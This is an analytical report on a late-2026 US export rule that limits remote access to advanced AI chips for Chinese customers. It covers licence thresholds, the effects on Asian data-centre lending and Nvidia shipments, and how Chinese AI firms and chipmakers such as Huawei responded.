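| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2.88 million | Just over 4 racks |
| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 4.32 million | Just under 3 racks |

The GB300 scores so much higher than the GB200 because Nvidia made it faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which helps more with running models than with training them. The two are about equally fast at the 8-bit arithmetic that developers often use in training. So the rule is stricter on GB300s than their value for training justifies.

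These amounts are small for a leading developer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s scores about 158 million, 13 times the threshold. The 32 racks that Indosat bought for INF Tech score 92 million, and the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's Japanese deal score 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

Still, 758 H100s could complete a 2023-scale training run of 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year, or train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in five to six months. The threshold slows developers more than it stops them, although the field moves so fast that a model arriving a year late may not be worth training.

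Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fills 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, the memory of 35 H100s. A provider could run about 21 copies without reaching the threshold, or somewhat fewer in practice because each copy also needs working memory. BIS says the rule targets computing power for both training and running advanced models, but it is better suited to restricting training.

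The rule's effect also depends heavily on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to companies in the plural. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s in one building, each is far below the threshold, but their combined 2,000 chips are well above it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the threshold works.

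### Linked data centres and recommender systems

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centres" to stop operators from staying under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in each of three Johor buildings, each building scores 6.3 million. If the buildings are linked, they count as one site with 19 million, and the operator needs a licence.

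Most cloud companies link their sites so they can move work away from a busy or broken building. An operator with many sites might therefore cross the threshold without renting out a large block. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That would be costly for a company that makes its money by keeping one large pool of chips busy.

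The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app or the products on a shopping site. BIS says it exempted them because they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations and has most of its users outside China, and to Chinese online shops that sell abroad.

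It is also hard to check, because a recommender can run on the same Nvidia chips as a language model, and a customer could use them for recommendations during the day and training at night. A provider that rents out whole machines often can't see what runs on them. It could demand records from the customer or watch for the steady, heavy load and network traffic of a large training run, but neither method is perfect.

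### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule depends on where the chips go and has no 12 million threshold. BIS says Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Sending advanced chips to any of the five, or transferring them within one, now requires a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

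Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if BIS receives certain reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only this part, so an American cloud company still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers abroad.

| Order | Does it need a licence? |
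|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator orders 100 H100s to serve banks in Kuala Lumpur | Yes, because the chips are going to Malaysia |
| A US cloud company orders 10,000 B200s for its own site in Johor and has no Chinese customers there | No, provided the reports are filed |
| The same US company plans to rent 1,000 of the B200s to a Chinese developer | Yes, because 1,000 B200s score 36 million |
| A Japanese operator orders 10,000 B200s for a site in Osaka and plans to rent 300 to a Chinese developer | No, because 300 B200s score 10.8 million |
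| The Japanese operator plans to rent 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No, because recommender systems are exempt |

The first two rows also show that the rule gives American companies an advantage. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same town doesn't.

A smaller part of the rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad. Factories that make advanced chips for other companies must presume that a design is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways they can do so when the designer comes from a country for which a licence is required.

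### Capacity reserved during the rush

Nvidia's own limit on Chinese business spared existing contracts, but the remote-access rule gives no such protection to companies that reserved capacity in early November. It depends on when chips ship and when a service starts, and signing a contract is neither. These are the dates that matter:

- **19 November 2026:** the rule takes effect.
- **21 December 2026:** the last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's analysis.
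- **19 January 2027:** public comments close.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers before the rule came out need a licence to continue.

A developer did best if it found idle chips in a finished data centre and started using them before 19 November. Its provider then had 90 days to obtain a licence. Those 90 days were useful by themselves, because 10,000 H100s could complete about three training runs of 10²⁵ operations in that time.

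A developer that had only reserved capacity was much worse off. If the chips had already been delivered, the provider would need a licence before it began a service above the threshold. If they had not shipped, the seller would need a licence too. Long contracts in the region take months to arrange, so most of the capacity that companies asked about after Huang's confession probably fell into one of these two cases.

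Small reservations had better prospects, which favoured the smaller AI labs in Reuters's account over the major cloud provider. A start-up that wanted 200 H100s already running in Johor was under the threshold, unless BIS counts all of a site's Chinese customers together.

BIS says it will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial. But a developer that needs a cluster in February can't count on a licence by then.

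### The draft with seven countries

Details of a draft had come out only days earlier in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which cited two people familiar with the process. According to 黃, who summarised that reporting on 14 November, the draft covered seven countries: the five in the final rule plus Norway and South Africa. It would have required licences to send them chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class or better, as well as more information about the buyer and checks afterwards. Data centres run by American companies could have avoided the licence by blocking remote access from China and certain other countries.

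The final rule is looser than the draft in some ways and much stricter in others. Norway and South Africa are off the list, and an American operator can rent small amounts of computing power to Chinese customers without losing its exemption. But the rule covers Hopper chips such as the H100 as well as Blackwell, and the control on serving Chinese customers applies worldwide. Under the draft as The Information described it, a Chinese developer shut out of Malaysia might have moved to Japan, where Tencent already rented. Under the final rule, that move would not help above the threshold.

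The remote access rule also makes the removal of Norway and South Africa less important than it looks. A Norwegian operator can order chips freely for European customers, but it needs a licence to serve a large Chinese one.

### Who wrote the rule, and when

BIS normally writes its own rules. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy and security staff) wrote this one and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, said in Stan's article.

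The statement came during a dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, as the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). On the day BIS filed the rule, President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. That evening the Commerce and Justice departments defended their record, saying that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

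Commerce may have used the press release to distance itself from a rule it had not wanted, or Treasury may have insisted on being credited. The press release is also hard to reconcile with The Information's report that Commerce was finalising the rule. Perhaps Commerce had a draft and the other two bodies took it over. That would explain why the final version differs from the one reported in the press, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

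Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. This plausibly explains the timing. The scandal had exposed Commerce to attacks for being slow, and The Information noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal also weakened Nvidia, which had opposed wider controls on overseas data centres, according to 황. Trump was leaving for Asia that same day and expected to meet Xi Jinping there. Announcing new restrictions on China at such an awkward moment suggests that the pressure at home was strong.

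The scandal probably made the government want to issue the rule at once, but it is a less convincing explanation of where the rule came from. The Information and Wiley Rein both call the rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster says that people in the industry had generally expected some of its changes.

### Arguments over the rule

Lawyers object most strongly to what the rule says about past deals. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers were legal. Wiley Rein states that before this rule, US export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from giving Chinese companies remote access. Operators could rely on two BIS opinions, and some borrowed billions of dollars on that basis.

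BIS defends the new control as a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how BIS reaffirmed that requirement in May. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that selling chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the seller knew the provider would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. But both the requirement and the warning were much narrower than a ban on ordinary commercial rentals. If such rentals had already been unlawful, there would have been little need for a new rule.

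Because of this uncertainty, operators may prefer to drop their Chinese customers quietly rather than apply for a licence, which might suit the government just as well. An operator that applies by 17 February has to tell BIS what it has been supplying and to whom. If BIS thinks some of those deals broke the law, an honest application could become evidence against the applicant.

Another objection is that the rule costs American companies sales. The Institute for Progress had expected extra rentals of 1.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027. That is about 9,900 GB200 racks, which would cost around $31 billion at the price Indosat paid. This is an upper limit on the loss, because it assumes that BIS grants no licences and that nobody else wants the chips. SemiAnalysis was already tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. China might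 also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

Supporters can answer that Nvidia would sell most of these chips to other buyers while demand for computing power is so strong, and that American cloud companies gain an advantage in the five listed countries. They also don't think sales should decide the matter. BIS says it is concerned that advanced models could help China's armed forces and intelligence services develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. RASA's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told Congress that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, and anyone who agrees would see revenue from Chinese rentals as a sign of how badly the controls were working.

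The hardest objection to answer is that Chinese developers could rent in smaller blocks. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers would have 7,000 chips, and every provider would stay under the threshold.

Ten separate sites can't work as one ordinary cluster. To train a trillion-parameter model together, each site has to send its results to the others, roughly 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That takes almost three minutes over a line of 100 gigabits per second. An ordinary training run repeats the exchange thousands of times, and ten thousand exchanges would add about 19 days. The delay is inconvenient but not prohibitive, and engineers can reduce it by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites pool their results.

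A licence requirement that depends on a provider's knowledge is weak when a customer spreads a training run across ten providers' sites, because each provider may know nothing about the other nine. BIS might reply that the sites are linked data centres, since the definition covers digital links, but the developer makes those links, not the providers.

The developer doesn't need to connect the sites to run models, because each site can serve its own users. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond to the rule by training in China and running their models overseas. Before the rule, many had done the opposite.

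The rule gives the US government a way to pressure countries that allow evasion. It lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting of the companies involved as possible consequences. These might persuade Malaysia or Singapore to check who is behind a shell company. They would do less about the ten small rentals, because nobody has broken the rule if each rental is under the threshold and the sites aren't linked.

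## Lenders, data-centre operators and host countries after the rule

Banks began holding back loans to Asian data centres within days of the rule, although operators already serving large Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. On 25 November, Bloomberg reported that four loans for data centres with Chinese customers, worth about $7.8 billion in total, were delayed, under extra review or missing lenders, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Bloomberg reported no cancellations.

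### Why a chip rule can stop a loan

Neoclouds are companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. Their lenders expect the rent to repay the debt, so until November a long lease to ByteDance was a good reason to lend to a neocloud in Johor. Now the chips need a US licence to enter Malaysia, and BIS also has to approve their use for a large Chinese customer. If BIS refuses, the neocloud may have no rent with which to repay its debt.

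The rule also makes the lender's collateral less reliable, because transferring repossessed chips to another company in Malaysia may require a licence. If several neoclouds lost their Chinese customers at once, their banks would all be selling similar chips.

Suppose a bank lends a neocloud $300 million at 3 percentage points above its own borrowing cost, earning $9 million a year. If there is a 20% chance that BIS refuses the licence, and a refusal would lose the bank 40% of the loan, its expected loss is $24 million, nearly three years' profit. Waiting three months for the decision would cost it about $2 million. The 20% and 40% are invented, but waiting would make sense even if the real risk were much lower.

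Few loans are small enough to avoid the problem. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell chips, a data centre would reach the rule's threshold for serving Chinese customers with only $14 million of B200s. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

### The four loans

The table shows how each loan stood in late November. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) identifies GMI Cloud as the borrower for the Thai site.

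| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, for sites in Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance, among others | Some lenders were holding off while they made further checks |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | ByteDance | Frozen, with several banks reassessing it |
| Digital Halo, for a site in Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba, among others | One bank had decided not to take part |
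| GMI Cloud, for a site in Thailand | $300 million | Tencent (expected) | A private credit fund had pulled out |

Bridge, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, accounts for 85% of the total. In October it was negotiating to more than double an existing loan to $6.6 billion, according to 钛媒体's *贝恩资本旗下Bridge Data Centres据悉拟将贷款规模扩大至66亿美元*, so more than $3.3 billion of that would be extra borrowing. On that basis, the four delayed deals involve at least $4.5 billion of new money, but not necessarily the full $7.8 billion.

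Dina (2026) reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citigroup and JPMorgan had added US export terms to Bridge's loan by 18 November, the day before the rule took effect. Bridge had once supplied Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the Huang scandal, so its banks had a reason to worry even without the rule. The clause makes Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. They could then demand repayment, but a borrower that has just lost its main tenant may be unable to pay.

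Aolani appeared to be in the worst position. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, was arranging its loan, and five lenders were discussing whether to withdraw. A day after Bloomberg's report, the Financial Times reported that banks had stopped providing about $500 million of agreed credit and that ByteDance might abandon the deal, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). The two reports almost certainly described the same loan.

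Digital Halo may still get its money. The arranging banks had fully underwritten its loan, meaning they had promised the whole amount, and planned to syndicate it by passing parts to other lenders. If the bank that declined was one of those other lenders, the arrangers would keep more of the risk but still owe Digital Halo the loan.

Banks were also finding it harder to reduce the risk on existing loans. The news slowed DBS's work on a deal to transfer the risk on about $1 billion of loans to investors, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

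### What banks now require

By early December the caution had spread beyond these four borrowers. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, describes two more. One is Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Indosat, Nokia and Nvidia are developing together, which signed a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion in September. Its lenders, which include Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank, were asking whether it could legally bring the chips into Indonesia and rent them out remotely. Despite Nvidia's involvement, syndication had stalled, and Zankore had not drawn any of the money.

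The second borrower, California-based PaleBlueDot, is seeking about $600 million and plans a site in South Korea to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea isn't one of the five listed countries, but a project of this size would probably exceed the worldwide threshold for serving Chinese customers. PaleBlueDot might still not need a licence if Xiaohongshu uses the chips only for recommendations, so the lenders have to know who the customer is and how it will use the chips.

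The case supports the law firm Katten's advice to its clients, as summarised by Faisal, that the main risk is an operator's mix of customers, not its location. Faisal also interprets the threshold as applying to all the Chinese customers at a site combined. If so, a lender has to check the small customers as well as the largest.

Manoj Purush, who runs the Singapore office of the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that lenders may require a borrower to show its US licence before it can draw money to buy chips. Data-centre operators may in turn ask their customers to:

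- identify who will use the computing power;
- report any change in ownership or use;
- help with licence applications.

Making the loan conditional on a licence protects the bank but leaves the operator exposed. Purush pointed out that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction work and interest on its other loans. Two people told Reuters that lenders might cancel a signed loan if a neocloud had not drawn the money and could not get a licence. Even a licence would not remove the risk completely, because Washington might later withdraw it, a possibility Zankore's lenders were also considering.

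Neoclouds were "scrambling to secure licences", according to Reuters's sources, but Reuters named no company that had applied for or received one. Nobody had publicly announced a licence by early December. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times in late November that nobody knew how to apply while the 90 days were running out, and called the result "absolute chaos". It was also unclear who should apply when one company owns the building and another owns the chips, and Reuters found that data-centre operators with neocloud tenants were asking for clarification.

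### Nvidia's halt on deliveries

Even operators with a willing bank faced a supply problem in late November. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that deliveries of Nvidia servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had stopped. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro then told their buyers that Nvidia would not allow the orders to go out. The Financial Times had three sources, and Nvidia declined to comment. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

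Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported on 17 November that Nvidia had warned its customers about the rule, telling them they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

The halt seems to have gone further than the rule, which allows licensed sales and exempts some shipments already on their way. The reports don't say whether Nvidia made an exception for American companies, as the rule does. Sales to Brazil need licences too, but Nvidia didn't stop deliveries there. So Nvidia may have been reacting not only to the licence requirement but also to the risk that servers in South-east Asia would end up in China or serve Chinese customers. It had good reason to be careful while Washington was asking what the company had known about Megaspeed.

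For a neocloud in Johor with only Malaysian customers, the halt was in some ways worse than the rule. The company could apply to BIS for a licence, but it had no formal way to appeal against a decision by Nvidia.

The halt's cost to Nvidia is hard to estimate. Its Singapore subsidiary recorded revenue of $104 billion in 2025, according to Radar Digital, but that figure includes sales to Taiwan and China.

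### Replacing Chinese customers

Asian operators responded by looking for American customers, according to the chief executive of Liquid Compute, who was quoted in a Bloomberg report covered by Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chips were falling, the article also reports. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis mention reports that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. An operator that had expected to spend 85% of its rental income on running costs and debt would have nothing left if rents fell by 15%.

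An operator's chances of finding new customers depend on what it owns. A company that rents out buildings can look for an American cloud company as a tenant, which can usually bring its own chips into Malaysia without a licence. A neocloud has to find a customer who wants the particular chips it has bought. Companies like Aolani that arranged much of their financing around one Chinese customer are in the weakest position. Industry sources told Mustaffa that data centres with established clients and a wider range of services might avoid the worst effects, and that Malaysia also hosts cloud services for social media and online shopping.

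DayOne, which rents out buildings, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, believed to be ByteDance. CFi.CN reports that DayOne has paused its plan to list its shares in the United States. To list, it would have had to persuade investors that this revenue was safe while nobody knew whether its customers' chip suppliers would get licences. The pause doesn't mean that ByteDance has stopped paying rent, and DayOne had secured its October financing before the rule. But it removes one way of raising money to replace debt if lenders become more cautious. CFi.CN also reports that a group including the investment firm Blackstone might reduce its offer for a set of Asia-Pacific data centres.

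SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, which AIAIAI.FYI reported, should not be added to Bloomberg's $7.8 billion in loans because one project can appear in both totals. A loan pays for buildings and chips, while cloud business normally means what customers pay to use them. Aolani, for example, was supposed to repay its loan from its contract with ByteDance. A customer can also cancel a contract before the bank cancels the loan behind it, which explains how SemiAnalysis can include cancellations when Bloomberg found none among the loans.

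$12.58 billion would rent about 157,000 B200 chips, or roughly 360,000 H100 equivalents, at the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan. That is a fifth of the rented computing power the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to add in 2027. The comparison is rough because AIAIAI.FYI doesn't say how much of the business involved Chinese customers or how much was only delayed.

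### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has the most to lose among the host countries. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved data-centre and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), according to Mustaffa. That was 35% of its total approved investment. Not all of this is at risk, since some of the money may not have been spent and some of the projects serve American companies or other customers whom the rule barely affects.

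A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". His figure is better read as a worst case, because he put Chinese clients' share of reserved electricity at half and so seems to assume that nearly all Chinese demand could disappear and that nobody would replace it. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, gave a milder description: "Capital has not fled the market, but has become more selective."

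The Malaysian government responded mainly to smuggling. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry then told data centres, through its investment agency, not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The ministry said it would not let Malaysia be used to get round export controls and would act against anyone who broke the law. The instruction did not cover ByteDance, Alibaba or any other Chinese customer that Washington had not blacklisted.

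This approach fits Malaysia's interests. The United States was its largest foreign investor in those nine months, with about RM60 billion across all industries. China and Singapore each contributed about RM38 billion. Acting against seven companies shows Washington that Malaysia is cooperating, and it does little to discourage Chinese investment.

Singapore's authorities were investigating Megaspeed alongside the Americans, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his country was working with the US to enforce chip export rules. Singapore was also exposed through its banks. DBS was arranging Aolani's loan, and United Overseas Bank was among Zankore's lenders. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks had begun reviewing their data-centre clients.

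Faisal reports that Singapore loan bankers expected lending for AI chips in South-east Asia to slow for six to twelve months. Analysts at the credit-rating agency S&P thought lenders and operators would probably stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule at once, because they had seen how far US policy could reach. But bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders weren't abandoning the industry. Data-centre borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region had raised $36.9 billion in 2026 by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, though most of that lending came before the rule. Nvidia has offered to guarantee some customers' debts, support the resale value of their chips or rent computing power from them.

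Natixis estimated that projects with Chinese owners and tenants received $3.6 billion, or 7.5%, of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for South-east Asian data centres since 2023. That share probably understates how much lending depends on Chinese demand. If Natixis counted only projects with both a Chinese owner and Chinese tenants, it left out companies like Bridge, which has an American owner and rents to ByteDance.

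## Chinese AI companies after the rule, to early December 2026

When the US rule took effect, the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led these models with a score of 337 on an index that puts old and new models on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

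The lag on this measure grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. It was 130 days when DeepSeek's R1 came out in early 2025, 95 days when Kimi K3 came out, and 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. Chinese developers were therefore keeping pace or catching up slightly before the rule.

Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models at about four months in September. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, wrote that American labs led Chinese ones by six to nine months. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. He also leaves out closed-weight Chinese models, which would matter if one were better than Kimi.

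### Delays and warnings

Tencent was the first large company to say the rule would slow it. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that having less advanced computing power could lengthen the development of a future generation of Hunyuan, the company's family of AI models. Chan reports that Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", no matter when a company started leasing capacity abroad. Tencent's deal in Japan dates from December 2025, but it is far above the rule's threshold, so its age doesn't exempt it.

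The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Alibaba was still assessing the rule. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 20 gigawatts could run about 14 million H100s, three times the computing power that the Institute for Progress expected all Chinese companies to have at the end of 2026. A target that large is many years away, so cutting it would have little effect on Alibaba's models in 2027. Alibaba's quarterly revenue from AI cloud and computing services had risen 53% in a year, to nearly 61 billion yuan.

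Start-ups reported more immediate trouble. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, according to reports by Reuters and The Information summarised in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November the company was aiming for the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

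The rule probably doesn't explain all of that delay. A model due in November should have finished most of its training before the 19th, and data centres that already served large Chinese customers could continue until 17 February. The rule may have contributed if some providers dropped Chinese customers early, or if Z.ai needed more computing power for the last stages of training. But AI companies also miss release dates for ordinary reasons.

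Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. According to Cornelißen, this warning applies if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to developing Kimi K3, so Moonshot had good reason to worry. That report fits the White House's accusation in July that Moonshot had trained on a cluster in Thailand, though it doesn't confirm the location.

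American AI companies were also making it harder for Chinese developers to distil their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats this and the chip rule as a joint threat. According to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out. If Kimi K4 is late or disappointing, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to chips and how much to losing better models to distil.

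### The 2027 budgets

On 2 December Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives (carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). None of the three companies commented.

| Company | Change to its Nvidia budget | Chinese chips it may buy or make instead |
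|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Considering moving up to half | Huawei, its largest Chinese supplier, and Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in |
| Alibaba | Moving part, amount undecided | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Moving part, amount undecided | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. That is more than the 23 billion yuan that Reuters had found in projects across China planned around restricted chips. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad.

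The companies had not decided how much to move because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, so Tencent's "half" is an upper limit for now. It would rise if the company lost access to Nvidia altogether, and two of the sources said most of the money would then go to Chinese suppliers. Keeping half in reserve makes sense while BIS might still grant licences to some of Tencent's providers.

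The companies may leave some of the money unspent. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to grow more slowly, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. The rule would give the companies little reason to limit their total spending if they could buy all the Chinese chips they wanted, so these forecasts suggest that they don't expect to find enough.

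### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a September analysis from Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of the B300. If all 1.5 million chips were 950s, they would have the computing power of 750,000 H100s.

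The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to rent an extra 1.8 million H100 equivalents abroad in 2027. If the rule stopped all of that growth and Huawei doubled its production, Huawei's extra chips would replace about 40% of the lost computing power. The shortfall would be much larger if the companies also lost the million or so H100 equivalents they already rented, which made up between a fifth and a third of their computing power.

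Half of Tencent's $4.2 billion budget would rent about 26,000 B200s at the price in its Japanese deal. Tencent would need around 120,000 Ascend 950s, or 8% of Huawei's annual output, to get the same computing power.

In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China already exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). SMIC is almost at full capacity and buyers already wait more than a year, so a company that joined the queue in December 2026 might get its chips in 2028.

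Other Chinese designs add less supply than their number suggests, because they also need a manufacturer. In September Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but Alibaba still needs a factory with room to make it. The November rule reduced the supply of rented Nvidia chips. It also reduced the supply of some Chinese chips that might have replaced them, by making it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung. By the end of the month TSMC had suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and was generally steering them to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are well over a decade old and unsuitable for a leading AI chip. Designers who lose access to TSMC will have to compete with Huawei for space at SMIC.

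### What Huawei has already built

Some of the best evidence about Chinese capacity comes from a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the operator has to remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that the site was running, and they judged that three of the four buildings were in operation.

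They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The images don't show what is inside the racks, so the estimate assumes that Huawei filled them with whatever it was selling four months before each building opened.

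Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, but Somala and Bye rate the newer 950 at only half of one. The two analyses probably compared the chips using numbers of different lengths. The 950's advantage is in the shorter numbers that developers increasingly use, but Nvidia's chips are also faster on those.

A site with 81,000 H100 equivalents is big enough to train a serious model. At the efficiency of a well-run Nvidia cluster, it could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in under four days and one ten times larger in about five weeks. So China can already build large training centres without Nvidia, but not many of them. Horinger had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, and only two of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Replacing the growth in overseas rental that the Institute for Progress had expected in 2027 would take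 22 sites the size of Horinger.

The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger and slightly more than Chinese companies in total were expected to be renting overseas at the end of 2026.

### Why training is harder to move than running

A developer that loses its Nvidia chips can move a finished model to Huawei chips much more easily than a training run. One reason is that the chips in a training run have to pool their results after every step, so one slow or broken chip can delay thousands of others.

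If each chip breaks down once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 has a breakdown about every four and a half hours. Engineers then usually restart the training run from the last saved copy. With 20,000 chips that are half as powerful, breakdowns come twice as often. When the same chips are running finished models, a breakdown stops only one copy of the model.

The links between chips make this worse for Huawei. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by joining far more of them, and Somala and Bye report that its planned systems will connect 8,192. Linking that many at full speed is impractical, so Huawei gives neighbouring chips faster connections than distant ones.

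Errors are also harder to find in training. When a developer moves a finished model to a new chip, it can run the same questions on both chips and compare the answers in an afternoon. It can also move 1% of its users first and switch them back if something goes wrong. In training, a small arithmetic error can build up over thousands of steps before anybody notices, and by then the developer may have wasted weeks of computing power.

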